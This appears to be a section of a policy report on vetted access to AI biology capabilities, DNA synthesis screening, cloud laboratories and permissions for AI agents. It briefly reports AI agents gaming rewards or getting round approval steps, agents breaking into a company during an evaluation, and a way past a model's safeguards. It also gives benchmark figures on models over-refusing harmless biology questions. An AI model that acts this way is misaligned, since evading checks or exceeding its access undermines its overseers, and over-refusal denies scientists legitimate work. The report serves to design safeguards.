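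A fallback is better for the user than a refusal, because the user still gets a capable model. How much the user loses depends on the gap between Fable and Opus, which changes with each release. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks done on a computer, give a rough idea of this gap.

| Fable version | Fable's score | Opus model in the same comparison | Opus's score |
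|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | Opus 5.5 | 58.7% |

On this test, a researcher moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 probably lost nothing, since the difference is close to the margin of error. A month later, the same researcher would have moved from a model that solved about half the tasks to one that solved under a third. Fable's scores already include some interventions by its safeguards, but few of these tasks seem to trigger them. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, less than a point above Fable 5.2. The test therefore indicates the models' general scientific ability but is a poor measure of what virologists lose.

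Molecular design better illustrates what the restriction withholds. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic chose the targets and reported the results itself, but laboratory results are stronger evidence than a quiz score.

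The gap in capability between a model and its fallback also determines how much the fallback protects the public. On a later protein-design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Sending an attacker's request to a model that is nearly as capable achieves little unless that model has safeguards too. The Opus models apparently do, since Anthropic's access programme for biologists loosens the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet as well as on Mythos.

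### Access for life scientists

Anthropic developed that programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government for biology professionals, and researchers can now apply. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. In November, it still described Mythos users as vetted organisations.

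Approved life scientists get safeguards designed for professional research and development instead of the ones that send such work to Opus. All other safeguards stay, so Mythos doesn't help an approved biologist break into computers or an approved security specialist with virology. This limits the damage from a mistaken approval more than a single "trusted user" status covering every field would.

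Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. It exempts some cyber customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic will store nothing. Drug companies with unpublished compounds may object to this storage, as they may to OpenAI's monitoring.

Being verified for a discount does not give a scientist permission to use the restricted model. In August Anthropic introduced a cheaper plan for principal investigators at academic and non-profit institutions, who can add members of their laboratories. A professor of virology could qualify for this plan and still find that Fable blocked professional biology questions. Anthropic could save applicants for the restricted model some trouble by reusing the plan's proof of identity and affiliation, as long as it still checked their proposed work.

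Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The company wants to find treatments for rare diseases, though a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. The company says it focuses on needs that the drug industry would not address, which reduces the overlap with its customers. Even so, it may one day have to decide whether a competitor can use its best model, which strengthens the case for an independent appeal.

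### The cyber programme's tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions for security specialists in much more detail. These conditions give some idea of what a mature programme for biologists might look like. The cyber programme has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
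| Defense Access | responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | none by default | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised attacks that test a system's defences | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized Access | authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

Higher tiers require stronger protection against stolen accounts and dishonest staff. An organisation applying for Defense Access must confirm that its users log in with a second factor and that it replaces the keys its software uses at least every seven days. For Red Team Access it must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities stay forbidden in all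 three tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

An owner or administrator of an organisation's account submits a single application, so staff don't apply separately. After approval, an administrator assigns access to a role or a workspace, depending on the product. On the cheaper Team plan, everyone in the organisation gets access. In the upper two tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application.

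The limits on the number of users are an unusual and useful control. If each user has a one in a thousand chance per year of misusing their account or having it stolen, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75 and 63% with 1,000. A very permissive tier should therefore stay small, even though people who need access less often would have the inconvenience of asking a colleague.

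Anthropic also makes excess access noticeable. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation using the developer console exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Lampson observed that people complain about too little access but rarely notice too much. Here, adding one person too many cuts off everyone in the organisation, so somebody will complain. A virology team responding to an outbreak might prefer a rule that refused only the extra person.

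Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply only for Defense Access. They show a government photo ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. This is more generous than GPT-Rosalind, which has no clear route for people who work alone. A small security firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or test report. A similar list of alternatives in biology would help the head of a new laboratory who has few publications.

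Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for its customers must apply again for each service, and the customers may not prompt the model or see its unedited answers. This prevents people whom Anthropic would reject from getting access through an approved firm. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind's API to internal work, possibly for the same reason.

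An earlier version of the rules, from October, lists reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers whether the organisation's main work is defensive, whether it mostly serves military, intelligence or police customers, and whether a government could force it to share its access. NIH worried about similar government pressure when it barred institutions in six countries. Anthropic instead weighs this risk alongside other factors, which is fairer to a good applicant in a country where the risk is high but makes the decision harder to predict or challenge.

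The programme requires customers to let Anthropic retain data, with an exemption for some organisations' internal use. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the records on computers the customer controls. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. This arrangement protects trade secrets and works well if one employee is dishonest, but works badly if the organisation is a front, because the people reviewing the warnings would be the ones who caused them.

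Not all of this would carry over to biology. A security tester can prove that the owner of a computer system has authorised an attack on it, and Red Team applicants must confirm that they get this permission before each test. A virus has no owner who can authorise research on it. The nearest equivalent is approval from a biosafety committee, but this shows that the committee considered the work safe to do in a particular laboratory, not that an AI model should help with it.

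### The order to exclude foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government placed export controls on them. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers of a way past some of Fable's computer-security safeguards. The order, which took effect immediately, required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

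In terms of attribute-based access control, the government had added nationality as a condition of access, but Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. It could either admit users whose nationality it did not know and break the rule, or exclude them all and lose legitimate users. Anthropic excluded them, so a rule meant to separate two groups of people blocked everyone, including American citizens.

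The information a company does have about its users is a poor guide to their nationality. A network address shows roughly where someone is, and a work email address suggests who employs them, but neither distinguishes an American at a Boston hospital from a French colleague at the next desk. Even the ID check in the current cyber programme would not establish every user's nationality, because Anthropic accepts driving licences as well as passports, and a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

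NIH's ban on institutions in countries of concern was easier to apply because applicants already had to name their institution and get its signature. NIH could therefore enforce the ban without closing its databases to everyone. A government that wants providers to base access on a new attribute should first find out whether they already have that information about their users, and allow time to collect it if they don't.

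The suspension of Fable lasted 19 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and government testers examined the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. It had lifted the controls by 30 June, and Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic could identify the organisations that used Mythos, and the new classifier applied to every user of Fable, so the solution did not depend on checking nationality.

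Anthropic also disputed how serious the reported problem was. It found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, excluding foreigners from Fable would have prevented little, even with a perfect passport check, because they could have got the same help from other models. For an access rule to work, the attribute it uses must be both checkable and related to the risk.

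### Suspicious work and uncertain intent

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found examples where its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons. The Korea Times reported some scepticism about the claim.

The claim is about what the work could have contributed to and doesn't establish what the users intended. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. This is a good reason to take suspicious requests seriously, but it can't show whether a particular user intends harm.

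If Anthropic blocks a researcher in such a case, it may have stopped an attacker or interrupted a vaccine project. It may never find out which, because an attacker and a legitimate researcher might both switch to another model. Counting every block as a prevented attack would therefore exaggerate how much the safeguards achieve.

Vetting gives the company more information for investigating suspicious use. The company can ask an approved laboratory's institution whether the project exists, which would let an honest virologist quickly clear up the suspicion and return to work.

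## DNA synthesis and automated laboratories: checks where designs become material

A vetted biologist can get detailed answers from GPT-Rosalind or Mythos, but a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Scientists who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria had to turn each design into DNA before they could test it.

Deciding who may obtain synthetic DNA is separate from deciding who may access information. A cancer researcher may have good reason to read about a viral protein but no reason to have the gene for it, while a vaccine laboratory may need that gene every month without ever using a restricted AI model. A check at production also works wherever the design came from, including a published paper or a downloaded model. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers "one of the few chokepoints" between biological know-how and the ability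 to act on it.

This stage may also be easier to supervise. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that as AI makes new hypotheses very easy to generate, the scarce resources will be the money and equipment needed to test them. If so, people who check physical work will see far fewer designs than people who check conversations with an AI model, and can spend longer on each.

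### How a supplier checks an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier as a text file and receive the DNA in a tube. Many suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes the common protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that covers roughly 80% of the industry. Members compare each order with known sequences, and a specialist reviews the order if the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen.

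Suppose a university laboratory orders the gene for a jellyfish protein that makes cells glow, and a vaccine institute orders the gene for a surface protein of a dangerous virus. Procedures vary between suppliers, but a careful one might handle the two orders like this:

| Check | Glowing protein | Viral surface protein |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | no match with a listed hazard | match, which a specialist confirms |
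| Identity | confirmed when the customer opened the account | confirmed again through contact details that the institute publishes |
| Institution | already known | supplier checks that the institute works on viruses and that the delivery address belongs to it |
| Stated use | no questions | customer explains the experiment |
| Biosafety approval | no questions | customer sends the biosafety committee's approval |
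| Decision | supplier makes the DNA | supplier makes the DNA, asks for more evidence or refuses |

The order for the glowing protein might go into production the same day, while the order for the viral protein has to wait for people at both organisations to answer emails, even if nobody doubts the institute. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

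A DNA supplier has better evidence of a customer's purpose than an AI company does, because an order is a fixed sequence that a reviewer can compare with the customer's explanation, while a chatbot user can change the subject mid-conversation. For example, someone who plans to test antibodies against one protein does not need the virus's whole genome. The supplier also has a delivery address, so an attacker who impersonates a professor must find a way to collect the parcel.

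Biosafety approval is also more useful here. A committee that approves work with a viral gene has considered the use of that material in that laboratory, which is the same use the supplier has to judge. But a small company or new laboratory may have no committee. A supplier that accepts only a committee's letter will turn away some competent customers who cannot get one from another institution.

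Suppliers also keep records that can help investigators. In companion guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends recording the customer's contact details, the sequence, the order and shipment dates, and the address. It suggests keeping these records for at least three years, or longer if that is not too burdensome.

Published tests of screening software have found gaps and disagreements between tools, and developers have since fixed some of these problems. The tests include *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) and the Microsoft study whose sensitive data IBBIS holds.

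### Exemption certificates

An exemption certificate lets a laboratory that studies a listed virus prove once that it may order particular listed material. Without one, almost every order would set off the same review. The laboratory's staff would have to explain the same project repeatedly, and the supplier's reviewers would get used to approving its requests.

SecureDNA, a free automated screening system, supports such certificates. Suppose the vaccine institute's certificate covers one viral gene, names one delivery address and expires in June. A supplier could then apply this rule:

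make the DNA if (the certificate covers every match) AND (the certificate is current) AND (the address is on the certificate)

An order for the viral gene passes without further emails. If the order also includes a toxin gene, the system stops it because the certificate does not cover the toxin. The system also stops orders placed in July or shipped to a researcher's home.

The certificate resembles a GA4GH visa, the signed digital statement that genetic archives can use to recognise an approved researcher. Like the visa, it can remain valid after the facts it certifies have changed. If the project ends in February, the institute should cancel the certificate then instead of waiting for it to expire in June. The certificate also does not stop an approved employee from misusing the material after it arrives.

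Some customers object to screening because their orders can reveal an unpublished drug. SecureDNA addresses this by letting a supplier check an order without showing the sequence to the system's operators or seeing the list of hazards. The check needs a secret key, which the system splits between several servers using Shamir secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each server holds one point on the line. Any two points are enough to find the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so an intruder would have to break into more than one server to get the key.

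### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States has never required every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Laws restrict who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and some of their genetic material, but they do not require suppliers to check customers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the government's approach to voluntary guidance from 2010. The government revised that guidance in 2023, and HHS (2023) still presented it as best practice.

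In April 2024 the US government made screening a condition of its research funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, laboratories with federal life sciences grants would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers could attest to their own compliance by publishing a statement or by sending one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025).

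On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted, in a letter asking whether a replacement existed, that more than 400 days had passed since the order. Meanwhile, suppliers could not easily tell what to prepare for. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that within days suppliers would have to start screening for sequences with dangerous functions, even those that did not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not published it.

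The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy is still a funding condition, but much stronger. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers, which check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The suppliers must use screening services verified by NIST, the US standards agency, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

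A laboratory that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control who orders DNA, but it may also lead them to forbid unusual but legitimate orders. Universities might restrict legitimate uses of AI in the same way if AI hosts adopted the institutional bans that Feldman and colleagues propose.

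The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. It does not apply to companies, laboratories or individuals without federal funding, and a later administration can change it. NIST's work also depends on funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federal grantees. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

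Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but worried that it does not cover very short orders and that it creates extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that it applies only to new benchtop synthesisers, although it encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. The old machines could remain a weak point for years. Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for the philanthropy Sentinel Bio that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

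The United Kingdom and the European Union have relied less on funding conditions. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers are not required to follow it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement, but only once the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it. As of late 2026, neither the UK nor the EU appears to legally require screening of DNA orders. Both require licences to export some dangerous biological material, but export licensing does not involve screening ordinary domestic orders.

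Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home has less reason to pay for screening. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

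Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers do not. This second goal may conflict with certification, since honest customers need to know which suppliers are certified. A law requiring every supplier to be certified would mostly remove the conflict, because uncertified suppliers could no longer legally sell DNA.

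### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory lets customers run experiments without visiting it. They submit a protocol, the instructions for an experiment, and robots carry it out while the customer follows the results online. Ginkgo Bioworks offers remote access to more than 70 instruments in Boston that prepare samples, move liquids, grow cells and take measurements. It is also giving research teams in a $1.5 billion US National Science Foundation programme time on these instruments.

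A cloud laboratory might let the head of a new laboratory in Malawi rent, for an afternoon, a machine she could never afford to buy. It also lets someone with little practical skill use equipment that once required a trained technician, so it has to replace some of the supervision that people used to provide in the room.

DNA screening covers only part of the work that turns designs into material. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* gives separate instructions to cloud and contract laboratories that do not "synthesize and distribute" DNA, because the 2024 framework's supplier duties were written for companies that do. A customer might send such a laboratory samples, or ask it to alter DNA it already has, and the DNA supplier may never see that work.

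Cloud laboratories do not appear to have a common standard for checking customers comparable to the gene synthesis consortium's protocol. Work on safeguards is at an early stage. In November 2026 Sentinel Bio announced a programme on physical checks beyond DNA synthesis, starting with automated laboratories, contract research organisations and materials such as live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design safeguards for the biological supply chain that are both effective and easy for honest users.

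A reasonable check would cover the customer, the samples, the protocol and whatever leaves the building. How strict it is should depend mostly on what leaves, because a customer who receives only a table of measurements gets much less than one who receives living material. A laboratory could let new customers run experiments and receive data after a basic identity check, but ship biological material only to institutions it has verified. This would resemble the output checks that UK Biobank plans.

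### Who may change or run a protocol

Inside a laboratory, access to a machine is too broad a permission. A student may need to see yesterday's results without being able to alter tomorrow's experiment. The invented vaccine institute, which let its technician run any design that a colleague handed over, could close that gap by dividing permissions by action:

| Person | View | Schedule | Change | Run | Approve |
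|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | own project | no | drafts | no | no |
| Postdoctoral researcher | own project | approved protocols | drafts | no | no |
| Principal investigator | own projects | approved protocols | drafts | no | scientific purpose |
| Technician | protocols in the queue | approved protocols | no | approved protocols | no |
| Biosafety officer | all projects | no | no | no | safety |

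A protocol needs both approvals before it can enter the queue, and nobody may approve a protocol they wrote. If the principal investigator wrote it, another senior scientist has to approve its purpose. Anyone in the room can stop the robot, since a needless stop wastes only an afternoon.

Approval has to apply to a specific version of the protocol, because otherwise someone could get a harmless draft approved and then edit it. The system can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The robot can then compare this code with the fingerprint of the queued version and start only if they match.

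It is better to approve a range of conditions than to require a new approval for every edit. Scientists adjust temperatures and volumes all the time, and a biosafety officer who receives fifty trivial requests a day may stop reading them. If the approval covers incubation between 30 and 37 degrees, a researcher can move from 32 to 34 without asking. A new organism or piece of DNA would still need a fresh review, because it can change what the experiment could produce.

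### AI agents with a researcher's account

An AI agent can design an experiment, send it to a laboratory, read the results and design the next one. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running, to find a cheaper recipe for producing a benchmark protein. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that they tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of the ingredients from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

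The project shows why a person can't approve every step. It averaged 6,000 mixtures per round. At one minute each, checking them would take 100 hours per round, and the reviewer would probably stop paying attention long before the end. A person could instead approve the permitted ingredients, the range of concentrations and the total number of reactions at the start of each round, and software would reject any mixture outside those limits. The reviewer would then make six decisions rather than 36,000, with time to consider each carefully. This approach suits an experiment that varies familiar ingredients, but not one in which the agent can choose new genes.

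When an AI agent works for a researcher, access decisions should consider the researcher's role and training, because the agent has no job that gives it authority, and passing a biosafety quiz would not make it accountable. But the researcher's certificate doesn't show that the agent will follow the protocol, so the laboratory should test the agent separately, preferably on a simulated robot, before connecting it to real equipment.

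The agent should also get less access than the researcher. A sensible rule is

agent's permissions = researcher's permissions ∩ project's permissions ∩ permissions for this task

where ∩ means that an action must be on all three lists. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher may read the pathogen dataset, schedule approved protocols and order DNA. She asks an agent to find the best temperature for growing harmless yeast. The agent needs to schedule one protocol within a set range, perhaps 200 times over two days. It does not need the dataset or the DNA account, so she should not grant access to either.

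The agent should have its own login, linked to hers. If it used her password, no one could tell its actions from hers in the logs, and the institute could stop the agent only by locking her out too. Borrowed logins have reportedly caused trouble at UK Biobank.

An agent can also undo the separation between jobs. The institute has the postdoctoral researcher write protocols and the technician run them, so that two people see each experiment. If both give the same agent access to their accounts, it can write and run a protocol before either of them sees it. The institute should treat each task as belonging to one person and require the technician to confirm the run personally.

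Tomašev and colleagues expect research tasks to pass along chains of people and agents that may cross institutional boundaries. Each transfer should preserve or reduce permissions, never add them. If a university's agent sends an experiment to a cloud laboratory's agent, the laboratory should be able to see which researcher started the task and what she authorised. Otherwise each institution may assume that the other has checked her.

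The laboratory's systems have to enforce the limits, because writing them into the agent's instructions is not enough. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are good at finding ways to earn a reward without achieving the intended goal. An agent rewarded for finishing experiments might try to get around an approval step. This concern is no longer hypothetical for computer systems, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The robot should refuse an unapproved protocol, however confidently the agent rates it as safe.

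A person should confirm any step that introduces a new organism or DNA sequence, goes outside an approved range, or sends material out of the building. The confirmation request should show what will physically happen, such as which sample the robot will use and where the product will go, because a person can't judge a long file of machine instructions in a few seconds. The request should go to someone with the authority to refuse, often the biosafety officer rather than the researcher waiting for the result.

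When an AI agent orders DNA and the supplier flags the sequence, the supplier should question the researcher directly, using contact details it already has, and wait for her to answer. The agent could instantly write a fluent explanation of the intended use, whether or not it was true.

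## How the schemes compare with one another and with the same access for everyone

The eight cases differ in whom or what the owner approves and in how much control the owner keeps afterwards. Two of them, the Biosecurity Data Levels and the NTI framework, are still proposals.

| Case | Restricted resource | What the owner approves | Who vouches | Does training count? | Where the limit applies | Appeal against a refusal |
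|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | genetic records of individuals | project, under a senior researcher | university's signing official | for some data | mostly the researcher's own computers | unclear, but applicants get a reason and can resubmit |
| All of Us | health records and genomes | person | institution | yes | the programme's platform | unclear |
| UK Biobank | health records, scans and genomes | person and project | institution | yes | platform since 2024, downloaded copies before | unclear |
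| Biosecurity Data Levels | hazardous new pathogen data | person, and at upper levels the intended use | unsettled | not among the main controls | owner's system at upper levels | yes, to an independent body |
| NTI framework | biological AI tools | person, and for the riskiest downloads the project | institution, or a record of scientific work | in the stricter checks, if a course exists | host's API, or a licence after download | unclear |
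| GPT-Rosalind | fuller answers to biology questions | organisation, which picks its users | organisation | no | OpenAI's computers, largely by monitoring | no independent appeal apparent |
| Claude Mythos | looser biology safeguards | mostly organisations | unclear | unclear | classifiers on Anthropic's computers | unclear |
| DNA synthesis | hazardous sequences | customer and order | institution and its biosafety committee | not in the usual checks | supplier, before shipping | unclear, but customers can send more evidence |

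Owners tend to examine projects closely when the resource will leave their control. NIH lets researchers take genetic data away, so a committee reads each plan first. All of Us, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the resource on their own systems and mostly judge the person or the organisation. They can watch how people use the resource, so they have less need to predict it. UK Biobank is an exception because it still reviews projects even though it has ended most downloads.

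Institutions vouch for applicants in most of the schemes. *BioTIER* points out that such checks exist in neighbouring fields but that nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity. Relying on institutions saves the owner a lot of work, but the same people, such as independent researchers and the staff of new laboratories, then have trouble with many of the schemes.

Training counts in about half of the schemes and is never enough by itself. No existing scheme clearly offers rejected applicants an independent appeal, and among the proposed schemes, only the Biosecurity Data Levels would guarantee one.

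### When tiered access beats uniform access

A simple calculation helps show whether any of the schemes is better than giving everyone the same access, which comparing the schemes with one another does not show. The owner of a resource can block everyone, open it to everyone, or check users and admit those who pass.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | number of legitimate users | 10,000 |
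| B | benefit of access to each legitimate user | 1 |
| M | number of malicious users | 2 |
| H | expected harm from each malicious user with access, beyond what they could do with alternatives | varies |
| r | false rejection rate | 0.1 |
| a | false acceptance rate | 0.05 |
| c | cost of checking each legitimate user | 0.05 |

The values are invented. Benefit, harm and cost all use the same unit, which is the value of access to one legitimate user. The three policies then score:

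block everyone: 0

open to everyone: LB − MH

tiered access: L(1 − r)B − Lc − aMH

If the owner opens the resource to everyone, every legitimate user benefits and every malicious user can do harm. Under tiered access, a share r of the legitimate users lose the benefit and all of them have to go through a check, but only a share a of the malicious users get access.

Subtracting the score for opening from the score for tiered access gives (1 − a)MH − L(rB + c). Tiered access is therefore better than opening when

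(1 − a)MH > L(rB + c)

The left side is the harm that the owner prevents by keeping malicious users out, and the right side is the burden on legitimate users. Tiered access is better than blocking when its score is above zero, which means

L((1 − r)B − c) > aMH

The benefit to legitimate users who get access, minus the cost of the checks, must exceed the harm from malicious users who get access.

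With the example values, the burden on legitimate users is 10,000 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 1,500, and the checks keep out 1.9 malicious users on average. Tiered access is better than opening access to everyone when H is above 1,500 ÷ 1.9, or about 789, and better than blocking everyone when H is below 8,500 ÷ 0.1 = 85,000. If half of the malicious users pass the checks, tiered access is better than both only when H is between 1,500 and 8,500.

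| H | Open to everyone | Tiered access, a = 0.05 | Tiered access, a = 0.5 | Block everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,800 | 8,490 | 8,400 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 3,500 | 0 |
| 50,000 | −90,000 | 3,500 | −41,500 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −190,000 | −1,500 | −91,500 | 0 |

An owner who could only open the resource to everyone or block it for everyone would open it when H is below 5,000 and block it when H is above that. At 5,000 both policies score zero, while tiered access with good checks scores 8,000. So checking users is most valuable when opening and blocking score the same.

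The two conditions also show how good the checks have to be. For tiered access to be best at any value of H, the lower limit must be below the upper one:

L(rB + c) / ((1 − a)M) < L((1 − r)B − c) / (aM)

L and M cancel, and the condition simplifies to a < 1 − r − c/B, or a < 0.85 in the example. The checks must admit malicious users less often than legitimate ones, by a margin large enough to cover the cost of checking. A lottery that admitted nine in ten applicants at random would not meet this condition. The number of malicious users affects where the range lies, but not whether it exists. If there were 20 instead of two, both limits would be a tenth as high.

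To illustrate the scale of H, suppose a year's access is worth $10,000 to each legitimate user and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If access raises a malicious user's chance of causing a pandemic by one in a million, the expected harm is $10 million, so H is 1,000 and tiered access is only slightly better than opening access to everyone. If it raises the chance by one in 100,000, H is 10,000. Tiered access is then clearly the best option with good checks, but blocking everyone is better if half of the malicious users would pass. At one in 10,000, H is 100,000 and the owner should block everyone. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of 100, so the calculation isn't enough to choose a policy, but it shows which unknowns matter most.

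### What the calculation leaves out

Stolen accounts could matter more than mistaken approvals. In the example, the owner admits 9,000 legitimate users and, on average, 0.1 malicious ones. Suppose each legitimate account has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being used by one of the two malicious users. That adds 0.9 malicious users on average, the same effect as raising *a* from 5% to 50%. An owner with many approved users might therefore reduce risk more by securing their logins than by interviewing applicants more carefully. The UK Biobank listings reportedly involved borrowed logins, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

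Using one false acceptance rate for everyone also hides the danger that insiders pose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. Suppose there are two malicious users. One is an outsider who has a 5% chance of approval and would cause 1,000 units of harm. The other works in an approved laboratory, is certain to have access and would cause 9,000. The average false acceptance rate, a, is 0.525 and the average harm, H, is 5,000, so the expected harm under tiered access appears to be 2 × 0.525 × 5,000 = 5,250, below the 8,500 units of benefit. Calculated separately for each user, the expected harm is 50 + 9,000 = 9,050, which exceeds the benefit. The averages understate the harm because the person able to do the most harm is also the most likely to pass the checks.

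Some malicious people will not apply for tiered access if they have to show a passport and know that their requests are recorded. If this keeps away half of all malicious people, the harm under tiered access halves and the upper limit doubles to 170,000.

The calculation also does not account for which applicants are falsely rejected. A rate of 10% could mean that every legitimate applicant has a one in ten chance of rejection, or that the owner rejects 5% of 9,000 legitimate applicants from established institutions and 55% of 1,000 from new or poor ones. The score is the same in both cases, although the second is much less fair and raises the equity objection to the NTI framework.

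Finally, the calculation assumes that legitimate users do no harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents, which are more frequent but usually less severe. AI may lead more hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories to work with dangerous materials without the biosafety procedures of a large institute. An owner who considered accidents would have more reason to require training, which the calculation counts only as a cost.

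### Evidence on refusals

None of the AI companies seems to have published how often its vetting wrongly rejects biologists. The evidence on what users lose under uniform rules is better and comes mostly from BioTIER, the July 2026 benchmark. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions for it and sorted them into three sets. The most dangerous set has 249 questions, on topics such as evading the screening of DNA orders. Another 149 concern dual-use research, including general methods for engineering viruses. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous topic.

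SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports tests that put every question to 52 AI models ten times. Other AI models judged whether each response contained what the question had asked for. Of the 398 questions in the two risky sets, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of harmless questions, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. According to the paper, the cautious models' mistakes were mostly on questions closely related to a dangerous topic. A biosafety officer might therefore notice these mistakes, though a student asking about ordinary cell biology rarely would.

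These figures cover only harmless questions, so they greatly understate what virologists lose. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 of the 398 risky questions on average. Even if all 14 were among the 149 dual-use research questions, it refused about 135 of those, or 90%. A verified tier could remove those refusals, which are a large part of B for a virologist.

A model can also refuse dangerous questions more often without refusing more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions barely changed. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points. So a customer who chose a model for its safeguards in May could have had quite different ones by July.

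BioTIER tests only single questions in English and does not try to trick the models. It also counts even a wrong answer as a failure to refuse, so its results show how much information a model might give away but are weak evidence of how much that information would help anyone.

BioTIER would let verified scientists ask about dual-use research, though perhaps not about officially listed pathogens. But it calls for developers to remove the most dangerous material from the training data and to have models refuse questions about it from everyone except specially vetted people who test whether the removal worked.

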